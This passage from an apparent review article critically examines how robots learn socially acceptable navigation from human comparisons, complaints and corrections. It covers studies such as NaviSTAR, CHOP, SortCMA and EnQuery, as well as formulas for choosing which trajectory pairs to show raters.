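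Four policies together come close to separating the effect of the network from that of the training method. SRNN is an older network trained on a handcrafted reward, and NaviSRNN is the same network trained on comparisons. STAR+PPO is the new transformer trained on a handcrafted reward, and NaviSTAR is the transformer trained on comparisons. When the robot had a 90-degree view, SRNN's social score was 80.4 and NaviSRNN's was 89.3. With an all-round view, the scores were 88.6 and 94.5.

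Eight people then met a real robot running each of the four policies in random order, without knowing which policy was in use. They answered the same two questions about comfort and naturalness, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 20 to 100.

| | Handcrafted reward | Learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80 (SRNN) | 89 (NaviSRNN) |
| Transformer | 86 (STAR+PPO) | 93 (NaviSTAR) |

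Changing the training method added 9 points with the older network and 7 with the transformer. Changing the network added 6 points without the new training method and 4 with it. So the training seems to have mattered somewhat more than the transformer that gives the system its name. The gains are modest. Seven points correspond to about a third of a step on each five-point question, and eight participants are too few to measure a difference that small with much confidence.

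The right-hand column doesn't isolate the benefit of asking people, because the learning algorithm also changes between columns. The policies with a handcrafted reward used PPO and those trained on comparisons used soft actor-critic, so no pair in the study differs only in the reward. The social score also has a worse version of FAPL's threshold problem, because STAR+PPO's reward penalises approaches within 0.2 m while the score counts discomfort within 0.45 m.

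### Later systems

Few later systems have learned from real people's comparisons and then driven among real people. Many studies do only one of these. *SPLC*, by Chen and colleagues, includes a short drive among five pedestrians, but its comparisons came from a simulated rater. *HALO*, by Seneviratne and colleagues, learned from yes-or-no answers and also drove near pedestrians.

De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback in Preference-Based Robot Learning*, collected comparisons from people but tested the robots only in simulation. Thirty-one people each judged the same 25 pairs of trajectories in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from a bystander's viewpoint, giving 2,325 comparisons in all. The researchers fitted a reward function to the comparisons from each display, mixed it with the task reward at λ = 0.2, and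 trained a policy on the result. They also trained a baseline policy on the same task without a preference reward.

This design comes much closer than FAPL's or NaviSTAR's to isolating the effect of the preference reward, and that effect was small. Over 1,000 simulated trips past one motionless person, the ordinary policy came within 1.25 m of the person on average. The policies trained on comparisons came within 1.33 m (virtual reality), 1.28 m (bystander's view) and 1.20 m (view from above). De Heuvel and colleagues describe the new paths as smoother in four example scenes, but on average all three policies turned more than the ordinary one.

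The test left little room for improvement, though, because the person never moved and the ordinary robot already kept more than a metre away. Raters may have had no reason to want more space. They also never judged the finished policies, so the study can't show whether training brought the robots' behaviour closer to what the raters wanted.

The largest system that meets both conditions is *CHOP* (2026). Seneviratne and colleagues took recordings of people steering robots around a university campus and drew alternative routes over the camera images. For each scene, raters compared the recorded route, copies of it rotated to the left and right, and a fourth route towards the side a rater had said the robot should favour. From each pair, they chose the safer or more appropriate route, considering obstacles, people nearby and progress towards the goal.

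The researchers used the raters' answers in two ways. The simpler was to train existing navigation policies to copy the route that won the most comparisons. The other was to fit a reward function that scores a route drawn on an image, then adjust each policy to produce higher-scoring routes, with a penalty for differing greatly from what the original policy would have done. The reward function predicted 83 per cent of raters' choices in new recordings.

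They tried both versions on three navigation policies and compared them with the same policies trained to copy the recorded routes. A four-legged robot with a camera had to reach a goal while pedestrians approached in an open indoor space, a corridor with glass walls and a narrow passage between desks. Each combination of policy, training method and setting got five runs, for a total of 135.

| Training | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions or interventions per run |
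|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded route | 9 of 45 | 0.96 |
| Copying the preferred route | 22 of 45 | 0.53 |
| Learned reward | 25 of 45 | 0.21 |

The first two rows make a cleaner comparison than any in the FAPL or NaviSTAR studies. Both versions started from the same policies, used the same images and learned by copying, and they differed only in the route they copied. However, besides choosing between finished options, the raters suggested a direction for the fourth route, and the program favoured that route in a tie. Some of the gain may come from these suggestions.

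The learned reward brought only three more successes than copying the preferred route, but it cut collisions and interventions by more than half. Results varied widely between policies and places. One policy went from no successes to five out of five between the desks, while another succeeded two times out of five there however the researchers trained it.

CHOP is mainly evidence about getting past people without hitting them. The robot had no separate obstacle avoidance, and the policies trained on recorded routes failed in four runs out of five, so basic competence had plenty of room to improve. The researchers measured success, clearance and collisions, but did not ask the pedestrians how comfortable they felt.

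FlowPilot, the sidewalk navigation system in *From Imitation to Alignment*, gets its preference pairs from operators' corrections rather than from people comparing two routes. When the robot is about to do something unsafe or rude, an operator takes over. The operator's correction becomes the preferred action, and the robot's own plan becomes the rejected one. The policy first learned to copy human operators and was then refined with about 13,000 video frames of such corrections from real streets, along with simulated corrections from a path-planning program.

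They tested it on 16 real routes totalling about 2.8 km. Operators controlled the robot for 2.0 per cent of the distance before the refinement and 1.2 per cent after it. The number of takeovers per distance driven fell by about half. This is useful to a delivery company, which has to pay the operators. But both figures depend on when the operators chose to step in, and someone on the pavement might have wanted them to do so sooner.

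## Can comparisons tune a planner without a learned reward?

Many robots already have a working planner whose behaviour depends on a few numerical settings. In the social force model, for example, these settings determine how strongly a virtual force pushes the robot away from people. Engineers usually choose them by hand. Instead, a person could compare trips made with different settings, while a program searches for the settings that produce the trips they prefer. This doesn't require fitting a reward function or training a new policy.

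### Sorting videos

In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) use comparisons to tune a planner without a learned reward. Their method, SortCMA, builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard search algorithm that needs only a ranking of the candidates, not how much better one is than another.

The algorithm keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the possible settings. The centre is its current best guess, and the spread covers the alternatives it still considers. In each round, the program draws several sets of settings from the distribution, runs the planner with each and makes a video of the result. An ordinary sorting routine then puts the videos in order, and whenever it needs to know which of two is better, it asks the user. If there are n videos, the one in place k gets the weight

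w = ln((n + 1) / 2) − ln k

For a planner with 12 settings, the software draws 11 sets of values per round by default. The winning video gets a weight of 1.79, the runner-up 1.10 and the sixth 0. The centre of the distribution moves towards the settings with high weights, and the distribution stretches in the directions where the winners lay. Its overall spread grows when the centre moves the same way in successive rounds and shrinks when the centre reverses. The user stops when the robot looks good enough, then compares the best video from each round to pick the final settings.

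Only the order counts, so someone who mildly prefers a wide pass and someone who insists on it give the same ranking. This avoids the scaling problem engineers face when they mix a learned reward with a task reward.

Sorting takes many comparisons, though. Keselman and colleagues gave each method 165 trajectories per scene, or 15 rounds of 11. Putting 11 videos in order takes at least 25 comparisons on average, so a full run needs about 380. Some searches produced the desired behaviour in three to seven rounds.

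When two videos look equally good, the user can leave the choice to a handcrafted formula, which in the navigation tests scored things like travel time and distance from pedestrians. Users did this almost half the time in later rounds. This spares them some tedious decisions, but it also means that the formula guides part of the search.

To see how mistakes affect the search, Keselman and colleagues replaced the user with a program that gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability. They used four mathematical test functions that are hard to optimise, with 4 to 32 settings. SortCMA still approached the best solution exponentially over a wide range of error rates. The largest errors often came from the final comparison of the rounds' winners, where a wrong answer can discard the best result. The test covered only random mistakes. A user who consistently misjudges distances in an overhead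 video would pull the search in one direction.

The search itself tends to produce near-identical videos, because CMA-ES draws most of its candidates from close to the centre. To avoid this, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, draw many candidates, group similar ones and show the user one from the middle of each group. They tested this on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four options 30 times. When a preference had 32 dimensions, the new version estimated it more accurately than plain CMA-ES (a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the true preference, against 0.46). With eight dimensions it did slightly worse (0.81 against 0.85). In every case, it showed users better options during the search. For a planner with 12 settings, it may therefore improve the user's experience more than the final result.

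### Four crowds and a survey

Keselman and colleagues tuned the 12 settings of a social force planner in SocNavBench, a simulator that uses the recorded paths of real pedestrians. They chose four crowded scenes (Hotel, Zara, Univ and ETH) and wrote a goal for each before they started. In Hotel, for example, the robot was to wait before crossing and pass behind people where possible. The researchers themselves then judged how well each video matched the goal.

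They compared the result with settings chosen in three other ways. The first set, the defaults, came from a study of how pedestrians behave. The second came from optimising a handcrafted score with six parts, including success, travel time and distance from pedestrians. For the third, called PrefGP, a program chose pairs for the researchers to compare, fitted a linear reward to their answers and picked the settings with the highest reward.

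The researchers recruited 150 people in the United States for an online survey. They excluded five who failed an attention check, five who took more than an hour and 27 who did not finish every video, which left 113. These raters first watched each robot alone, with collisions marked, and rated from 1 to 7 how competent it seemed and how wary they felt of it. SortCMA did best in Hotel and slightly better than the rest in Univ. In Zara and ETH it was within one standard error of another method.

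The raters then saw all four robots in one video per scene and ranked them by how they thought robots should move. This time the video did not mark collisions. The table gives the share of raters who placed SortCMA above each alternative.

| Scene | Above the handcrafted score | Above the default settings | Above PrefGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 45% | 77% | 87% |
| Zara | 68% | 81% | 91% |
| Univ | 27% | 31% | 55% |
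| ETH | 27% | 19% | 64% |

SortCMA won clearly in Zara, tied with the handcrafted score in Hotel, and lost to both that score and the default settings in Univ and ETH. The reversal in Univ is the most striking, and may have happened because the other robots moved in a way that people liked but ran into pedestrians, and raters could no longer easily see the collisions. The survey can't confirm this explanation because the format changed at the same time, from scoring one robot to ranking four.

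The handcrafted score is the most important baseline here because, once written, it needs no human answers. SortCMA beat it in two scenes on the ratings and in one on the rankings, a modest gain for hundreds of comparisons. However, the researchers had tuned the robot to their own goals and never told the raters what these were, so the survey tested whether the raters shared the researchers' preferences as much as whether the search worked.

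The search and the survey also used the same scenes, so it is unknown how well the settings would work in a new crowd. Keselman and colleagues found that cycling through the four scenes during a single search worked about as well as optimising for all four together, but that test used the handcrafted score in place of a person.

Disagreement between users is a harder problem, since a distribution with one peak can settle on only one kind of behaviour. *Learning From People* (Shih, 2026) tested a version with several peaks. In each round, one of two simulated users with opposite goals ranked the candidates. When each user answered half the time, the search with one peak found neither user's favourite, and adding peaks made the search more likely to find both. When one user answered 75 per cent of the time, the searches with several peaks tended to find just one favourite. The search could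 therefore still miss the behaviour a minority prefers, such as having the robot stop and wait.

### A reward that left the robot short of its goal

Keselman and colleagues also used logistic regression to fit a reward function to the comparisons from SortCMA. The function was a weighted sum of SocNavBench's metrics. They then searched for the planner settings that maximised this reward. The resulting robot did not show the behaviour they wanted in any of the scenes, and in the illustrated example it never reached its goal.

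One possible reason is that a weighted sum is linear, so it penalizes every second of delay equally. It can't represent a preference for waiting at the edge of a stream of people but hurrying once there is a gap, unless one of the metrics measures that. A neural network that scores each state and action could learn this preference.

The comparisons may also have been too narrow. SortCMA soon concentrates on good settings, and if the robot arrives in nearly all the videos, the answers contain little information about how bad it is not to arrive. A neural network trained on these answers would have the same gap in its data. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm, whose reward was a neural network, failed in a similar way.

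The failure is therefore evidence against this linear reward, fitted to these answers, and PrefGP's low scores in the survey support the same conclusion. The failure isn't evidence that neural rewards fail, because Keselman and colleagues didn't train one. FAPL learned a neural reward, and its robot reached its goals.

The episode does show a practical advantage of searching directly. In SortCMA, the user watches the candidates and so ranks a robot that stops halfway last.

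### One policy with adjustable settings

A classical planner can change its settings instantly, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning normally has to be retrained. Choi and colleagues at Naver Labs avoided this by training one policy that takes its settings as an input. Three of the seven settings are part of the reward: the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the shortest acceptable time to a collision with another agent, and the penalty for going below that time. The other four limit the robot's speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.

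During training, ten simulated robots drove through mazes together. Each got random settings at the start of an episode, so the policy learned how to behave under all of them. This adaptable policy performed nearly as well as policies trained for one fixed setting, scoring higher in 12 of 27 tests.

The remaining task is to find which values of the seven settings people like. The program applies the Bradley-Terry model to the settings themselves instead of to rewards summed along a trajectory. A Bayesian neural network estimates how appealing each combination of settings is and how uncertain that estimate is. The method therefore contains a neural network trained on preferences, but the network's input is seven numbers, and no policy learns from its output.

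Dance and Choi (2020) point out that users don't have to wait for reinforcement learning to finish before they answer the next question, and that the planner can enforce a speed limit, whereas a penalty would only discourage speeding. A café robot could also use different settings for carrying full cups out and bringing empty ones back.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on that kind of robot. Three robotics researchers and two user-experience designers first agreed that a drinks robot should move at about walking speed, avoid frequent changes of direction and keep its distance from people. Each then answered 20 queries about simulated trips, 100 in total. They found it hard to judge speed and closeness from the simulation, so Choi's team also showed them figures for both, along with running totals of several reward terms. The selected settings allowed a top speed of 1.04 metres per second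 and penalised the robot whenever a collision was less than 3.53 seconds away.

The same five people then compared this robot with robots that used random settings. They preferred it in 27 of 30 simulated pairs and in 28 of 30 pairs of videos from a real café, this time without the extra figures.

The results strongly favour the tuned robot, but the baseline was weak. Its random settings could include almost no penalty for collisions, or a top speed of 0.33 metres per second. Dance and Choi conclude that people are more likely to prefer the tuned robot to one tuned by an expert's guesses, but the expert had guessed only the two ends of each range. Settings an engineer chose for the café would have been a fairer test. The five participants also shared one robot, and the model did not account for differences between them.

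Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, used a similar design for robots that look for objects in simulated houses without pedestrians. Their policy takes weights for five objectives, such as safety, speed and exploration. They measured how closely the weights inferred from people's answers matched those chosen by experts, with 1 as a perfect match. Weights inferred from 50 ordinary comparisons scored 0.36, which is worse than weighting all five objectives equally, since that would have scored at least 0.45. With 500 comparisons the score rose to 0.90.

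Comparing small groups of trajectories worked much better. Each group contained two trajectories made with the same weights, which made it easier to see what the weights did. Twenty-five such comparisons brought the score to 0.94. New raters then chose between trajectories made for different situations, such as searching quietly at night or in a hurry. They picked the one meant for the situation 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the weights came from 50 ordinary comparisons and 50 per cent expected from guessing.

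The more recent *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users state their preferences in speech or writing. The system stores these as rules tied to a room, the lighting or the presence of people, and a language model turns the rules that apply into weights for the policy. That policy comes from *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) and estimates the future reward for each objective separately. De Heuvel and colleagues suggest that a single estimate of the total, as in Choi and colleagues' policy, may handle the trade-offs less well.

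### Complaints

In *Socially-Aware Robot Planning via Bandit Human Feedback*, Luo, Zhang and Zavlanos (2020) ask even less of people, who either complain about a path or stay silent, without giving reasons. The program doesn't receive their locations either. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, because the program gets results only for the options it tries.

The program starts with a path of waypoints. It shifts the waypoints in a random direction to make one new path and in the opposite direction to make another. A conventional planner adjusts both so that the robot can drive them without hitting obstacles. If one path draws five complaints and the other three, the program moves the original path towards the one with three, by an amount proportional to the difference. It repeats this until nobody complains. If both paths draw the same number, the program has no basis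 for choosing a direction.

Luo and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people, standing in a square 20 units wide. Each person had a private circle with a radius of 0.3 to 0.7 units and complained if the path crossed it. In a second version, people also indicated which part of the path bothered them, so the program could leave most of the rest unchanged. The table shows averages over 20 trials.

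| People in the square | Rounds needed, complaints only | Rounds needed, with the place indicated | Path length, complaints only | Path length, with the place indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| 40 | 12.2 | 7.8 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| 60 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 43.9 | 38.0 |

Indicating the place helped most in dense crowds. With 60 people, the program failed to find a complaint-free path in five of 20 trials when it was given only the complaints, and in one when it was also given the place.

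Luo and colleagues consider the number of requests low enough for practical use, but people still have to sit through a lot of paths before the planner is tuned. Each round involves two trial paths and a check of the updated one, so 18 rounds means about 55 paths, with 60 people ready to react to every one.

The method also assumes that people stay where they are while the program searches, then move quickly to a new spot. This may suit an office where people work at desks, but not a corridor where they walk towards the robot. In a test with 50 people who moved from time to time, three requests after each move were enough to reduce complaints noticeably. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when the goal is in a narrow passage, and that it can't easily handle complaints about a robot staying too far away.

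### Choosing between them

| | SortCMA | Naver Labs' method | Planning from complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs to start | A planner with adjustable settings | A policy trained in advance on the whole range of settings | A starting path and a planner that avoids obstacles |
| What it assumes about people | They can put similar videos in order | One combination of settings suits everyone | They stay put during the search and complain whenever something bothers them |
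| What their answers can change | 12 settings of the planner | Seven settings of the policy | The path itself |
| What it asks of them | About 25 comparisons per round | 100 comparisons in the café test | A reaction to each of up to several dozen paths |

For a company that wants to adapt a robot to a new building, Naver Labs' method looks the most practical, because it needed the fewest comparisons and people tried the result on a real robot. SortCMA is easier to set up when a planner already exists, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the user's preferences. But nobody has compared the two on the same task, and the comparison counts come from searches with different goals.

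A planner's adjustable settings also limit what people can teach it. Suppose raters object when the robot drives between two people who are talking. Tuning can make a social force planner keep further away from everyone, but it can't make the planner recognise a conversation. The Naver Labs policy receives only distance readings, its own motion and the direction of the next waypoint, so it can't recognise one either.

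A robot that plans from complaints could end up going around two people who are talking, because they would object until it did. But it would not learn that they were talking, so the next pair would have to complain too. After the first pair left, the robot would probably keep making the detour, since nobody complains about a path that avoids an empty spot.

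## Which pairs of trajectories should people be asked about?

A robot in training produces far more pairs of trajectories than anyone could judge. Just 1,000 trajectory segments form 499,500 possible pairs, and many of these would give the program very little information because one segment is obviously better or the two look alike. Many systems therefore use active query selection, in which a formula scores many candidate pairs and the rater sees the one with the highest score.

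### What an answer is worth

The simplest formula favours pairs for which the program can't predict the answer. If p is the probability of the answer "A" under the current reward function, the uncertainty of the prediction is its entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain. FAPL chose most of its queries by this kind of predictive uncertainty.

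However, the program may predict 0.5 either because it has too little information about what the rater wants or because the two trips are equally good. In the second case, asking wastes the rater's time.

Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about a rater, that they mainly want the robot to keep its distance or that they mainly want it to hurry past. One candidate query compares a wide, slow pass (A) with a narrow, quick one (B). The rater would choose A with a probability of 0.9 under the distance hypothesis and 0.1 under the speed hypothesis. Another query compares a pass on the left (A) with the mirror image of the same trip on the right (B), and the probability of choosing A is 0.5 under both hypotheses. The average prediction is 0.5 for each query, so a rule that ranks queries by the uncertainty of the average prediction ranks the two equally.

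If the rater picks the wide pass, the probability of the distance hypothesis rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The uncertainty about the rater falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information. An answer about the mirror images provides no information because it leaves both hypotheses at 50 per cent.

Information gain measures this difference. If pᵢ is the prediction of one hypothesis and p̄ is the average over all of them, then

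information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this measure to choose a robot's questions in *Asking Easy Questions*. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program already had the right hypothesis, which comes from the rater's own indecision. Comparing the wide pass with the quick pass scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and comparing the mirror images scores 1 − 1 = 0.

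Bıyık and colleagues offered information gain as a replacement for volume removal, the method of Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In volume removal, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and clearance, and the program keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that those weights gave to the answer. The total shrinks, and the amount by which it shrinks is the volume removed. The program picks the query that removes the most volume even if the rater gives the less helpful answer:

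volume removed = the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄

Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal learned the right reward faster in simulated driving than methods without active selection. But its formula again depends only on the average prediction. An answer about the mirror images halves the probability of both hypotheses, so it removes half the volume but leaves the odds between them at one to one. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query made of two identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score. They think volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query is imperfect and tends to stop at another pair.

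A fourth rule is to train several reward functions on the same answers and pick the pair on which their predictions vary most. *EnQuery* notes that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this rule in 2017. The table compares the four rules on the two queries.

| Rule | Formula | Wide pass or quick pass | Mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | H(p̄) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | The smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
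| Disagreement | Average of (pᵢ − p̄)² | 0.16 | 0 |
| Information gain | H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ) | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Disagreement and information gain usually rank queries the same way, but not always. Suppose two hypotheses give predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 for one query, and 0.59 and 0.99 for another. The disagreement is 0.4 in both cases, but the information gain is 0.12 bits for the first query and 0.21 bits for the second. The second query is better because the rater's answer is almost certain under one of the hypotheses.

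Both rules need a varied group of reward functions. If all of them score slowness as if it were leaving room, they will agree, and neither rule will pick the query that exposes the mistake.

Actively selecting pairs is easiest when the reward has only a few weights. According to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), the number of parameters in a neural network can make active selection impractical or remove its advantage. The paper instead uses a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that can fit curved relationships and gives an uncertainty with every estimate. People used this method to teach a robot arm a version of mini-golf. It still needs a short list of features, so it couldn't work directly from a camera image.

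The hypotheses can also represent different kinds of people. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a system that trains on many users' answers, then picks the set of queries with the highest information gain about which kind of person the current user is. In a corridor, such a query might distinguish people who want the robot to stop from people who want it to keep moving along the wall.

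### Questions that people can answer

A formula that doesn't account for what the rater can perceive can produce questions that nobody can answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal would have it ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better, because the answer would cut the range in half, but a person watching could not see the difference.

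Selecting by information gain avoids such questions without any extra rule. When two trips are nearly alike, their total rewards are nearly equal under every hypothesis, so the Bradley-Terry model gives either choice a probability of about 0.5. The second term of the formula then nearly cancels the first, leaving an information gain close to zero. The best questions are ones the rater can answer easily but whose answers the program can't predict.

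Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people who taught a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 who taught a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, and rated how easy each was. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks. Several times, they couldn't tell apart the pairs chosen by volume removal. The researchers then let them compare the best driving and tossing under the reward learned with each method, and people significantly preferred the results of information gain.

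The program can also let people say that two trips are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues added a threshold δ, the smallest difference in total reward that a person notices. The probability of each answer is then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R_B − R_A))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A preferred) · P(B preferred)

With δ = 1, a rater calls two trips "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when their totals are equal and 10 per cent of the time when they differ by 3 points. In simulations, offering the "about equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

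A further extension subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one based on the time it takes to answer. The program stops when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question. Bıyık and colleagues proved that stopping there is optimal, because later answers can't make a question more informative on average than it already is. An engineer still has to choose how many bits to subtract for each minute of the rater's time.

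Their model counts a question as easy when one trip has a much higher total reward than the other. People may also find a question hard for other reasons, for example when one robot leaves more room but brakes abruptly and the other does neither. One of the cost functions that Bıyık and colleagues tried therefore favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but in navigation a pair that differs only in clearance can show only that the rater likes more room, which an engineer could have guessed. Pairs must differ in both clearance and travel time to show how many seconds of delay the extra room is worth.

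*SENIOR* (2025), a method for robots that learn from comparisons, likewise looks for pairs of segments that are both meaningful and easy to compare.

### Several questions at once

Choosing the best possible question takes time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that their computer needed 79 seconds to design a single question by volume removal in a driving simulator, and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. A rater who answered 150 driving questions would spend more than three hours waiting.

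To save time, they chose ten queries at a time from a large pool prepared in advance, which cut the time to 5.5 seconds per driving query, or about 14 minutes for 150. Several raters can also work through a batch in parallel, if the engineers are willing to learn one reward for all the raters.

The ten highest-scoring queries usually make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. Bıyık and Sadigh describe each query by the difference between its two trips. If one trip leaves 0.7 m more room and takes 2 seconds longer, the description is (0.7 m, 2 s), wherever the trips took place. Two queries with almost the same description are nearly redundant. Bıyık and Sadigh's successive elimination method starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries, finds the two with the most similar descriptions and drops the one with the lower score, repeating this until ten are left.

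Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced volume removal with information gain and developed a more principled way to balance quality against variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. For two queries with information gains q₁ and q₂, the score of the pair is

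q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

where s is their similarity, from almost 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. Two queries worth 0.5 bits each with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.012. If the second query is worth only 0.4 bits but the similarity is 0.1, the score is 0.040. The program would choose the more varied pair, although its queries are worth less individually. For larger batches, it adds one query at a time, always the one that raises the score of the whole set most.

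The researchers tested the methods on 100 randomly generated reward functions in each of five simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with an arm. The determinantal method learned fastest in four tasks and successive elimination in the fifth. Choosing each query took about three seconds. However, the test suited the methods well, because the simulated raters never made mistakes and the reward was always a weighted sum of a few known features.

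Ten people also answered 150 queries each in two of the tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. This shows the method can learn from people, but no group answered randomly chosen queries, so the study can't show how many answers were saved by selecting the queries.

### Segments that look different

Describing a query by clearance and time works only if engineers have already listed the features that matter. VARIQuery (2023), by Marta, Holk and colleagues, learns its own description of each segment with a variational autoencoder. This consists of two neural networks. One compresses the sequence of states in a segment into a few numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the segment from those numbers. The numbers have to capture the main ways in which segments vary, so similar movements end up close together. If z_A and z_B are the compressed versions of two segments,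 the distance between them is

‖z_A − z_B‖

According to *EnQuery*, VARIQuery picks segments that are far apart by this measure and also takes the current estimates of the reward function into account. In a corridor, this would keep the program from asking about two passes that differ by a centimetre or two. The autoencoder doesn't need answers from people, so the program can use it from the first question, when the reward function is still close to arbitrary.

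Two segments can be far apart in such a representation without differing in a way that people care about. For example, one might show the robot at the north end of the hall and the other at the south end. Segments that are far apart could also differ in so many ways that the rater's choice is hard to interpret. *CLARIFY*, a 2025 method, addresses the first problem by using people's answers to shape the representation. It places segments far apart if raters clearly preferred one to the other, so the program can avoid pairs that people would struggle to compare.

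### Questions about what the robot does now

All these rules try to improve the reward function, but the policy determines how the robot behaves around people. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that queries chosen to improve the overall quality of the reward function don't necessarily improve the robot's performance. Suppose a robot has learned to keep at least a metre from everyone. Its stored trips still include collisions and near misses from early in training, and the reward function's ranking of two collisions may be very uncertain. A person's answer about that pair would improve the reward function but would hardly change how this robot drives.

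Recent studies of simulated robots address this point. According to *Policy Likelihood-based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many selection rules fail to help because they draw on outdated experience that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. It favours segments that the current policy would be likely to produce. *DUO* (2025) combines this idea with two older ones, choosing queries that are also uncertain and different from each other. For programs that can learn only from a fixed set of recordings, *OPRIDE* (2026) describes selection by disagreement between reward functions as an inefficient way to find the best policy.

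Tien and colleagues' spinning arm example supports asking people about the robot's current behaviour, because the original data contained no pair showing fast spinning for a selection rule to find. But a competent policy tends to produce similar trajectories, so the robot still needs a way to generate alternatives.

### Traffic rules for a factory robot

In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) let people shape the routes of a mobile robot in a simulated factory. The 31 participants, mostly from an engineering faculty, first drew an average of 21 traffic rules each on a map. They could mark one-way and two-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The program then showed them pairs of routes for the same errand, with the duration of each route and the rules it broke. Each participant answered up to 20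 of these queries.

The program assumes each rule is worth some number of seconds to the user and has to find out how many. Suppose the current route obeys every rule and takes 60 seconds, while an alternative cuts through an area to avoid and takes 45. If the user accepts the alternative, keeping out of that area is worth at most 15 seconds to them; if they refuse, it is worth at least 15. Each answer eliminates some of the possible values, and the program builds the next alternative from those that remain. It considers several errands and asks about the one where the alternative would save the most time, so it chooses questions for large improvements rather than directly for information.

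Users accepted the alternative in 44 per cent of the queries, and all but one accepted at least one. On average, the robot's errands took 1.81 times as long with the original rules as they would have without any rules, and 1.55 times as long after the queries. The improvement was largest for users whose rules had slowed the robot most. Many users had evidently not realised how much their rules would slow the robot.

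Some of this gain came from the program's design. It began by treating every rule as unbreakable and relaxed a rule only when an answer allowed it, so the changes were likely to make the robot faster. Participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10. All of them received queries chosen by the program, so the study doesn't show whether random queries would have worked as well.

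The program assumed that people never make mistakes, but four of the 31 users gave answers that contradicted each other under its model. With that assumption, one careless answer can permanently rule out the right values. Some users rejected a route because it broke one important rule and one minor one. They would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone, but had no way to say so. Others were frustrated when they disliked both routes. Almost half of the users wanted to change their rules while answering.

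The participants were also supervisors who looked at a map and judged where the robot should drive and how much time it should save, without having to walk past it.

### Four routes for the same trip

Wilde and colleagues' users could easily compare two routes because both were for the same errand. Such pairs are often unavailable for robots trained by reinforcement learning, because a deterministic policy always takes the same route in the same situation. Researchers usually show raters short segments of trips from different places instead. A rater might then have to decide whether a robot rounding a pillar is more considerate than one crossing an open hall, which is hard to judge.

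For *EnQuery* (2024), de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz trained four policies that take different routes for the same start, goal and scene. They first trained one ordinary policy, made four copies of it and trained these further on the same reward. To drive them apart, they added a term to the training objective that rewards each policy for choosing different actions from the other three in the same situation:

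bonus = κ · (d/8 + 1/4) · Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is the policy's own action, aⱼ is the action of each other policy, d is the distance to the goal in metres, and κ sets the strength (leaving out a constant for the number of controls). The factor in brackets is 1 at 6 m from the goal and 0.25 at the goal, so the policies can spread out early in the trip but have to come together at the end. A separate penalty stopped them from differing merely by driving in loops.

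The strength κ needed careful tuning, because the policies soon failed to reach their goals when it rose above about 0.07. At the chosen value of 0.0625, they succeeded on 91 per cent of trips, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary policy. Some policies went round an obstacle on the other side, and some kept further away from the person.

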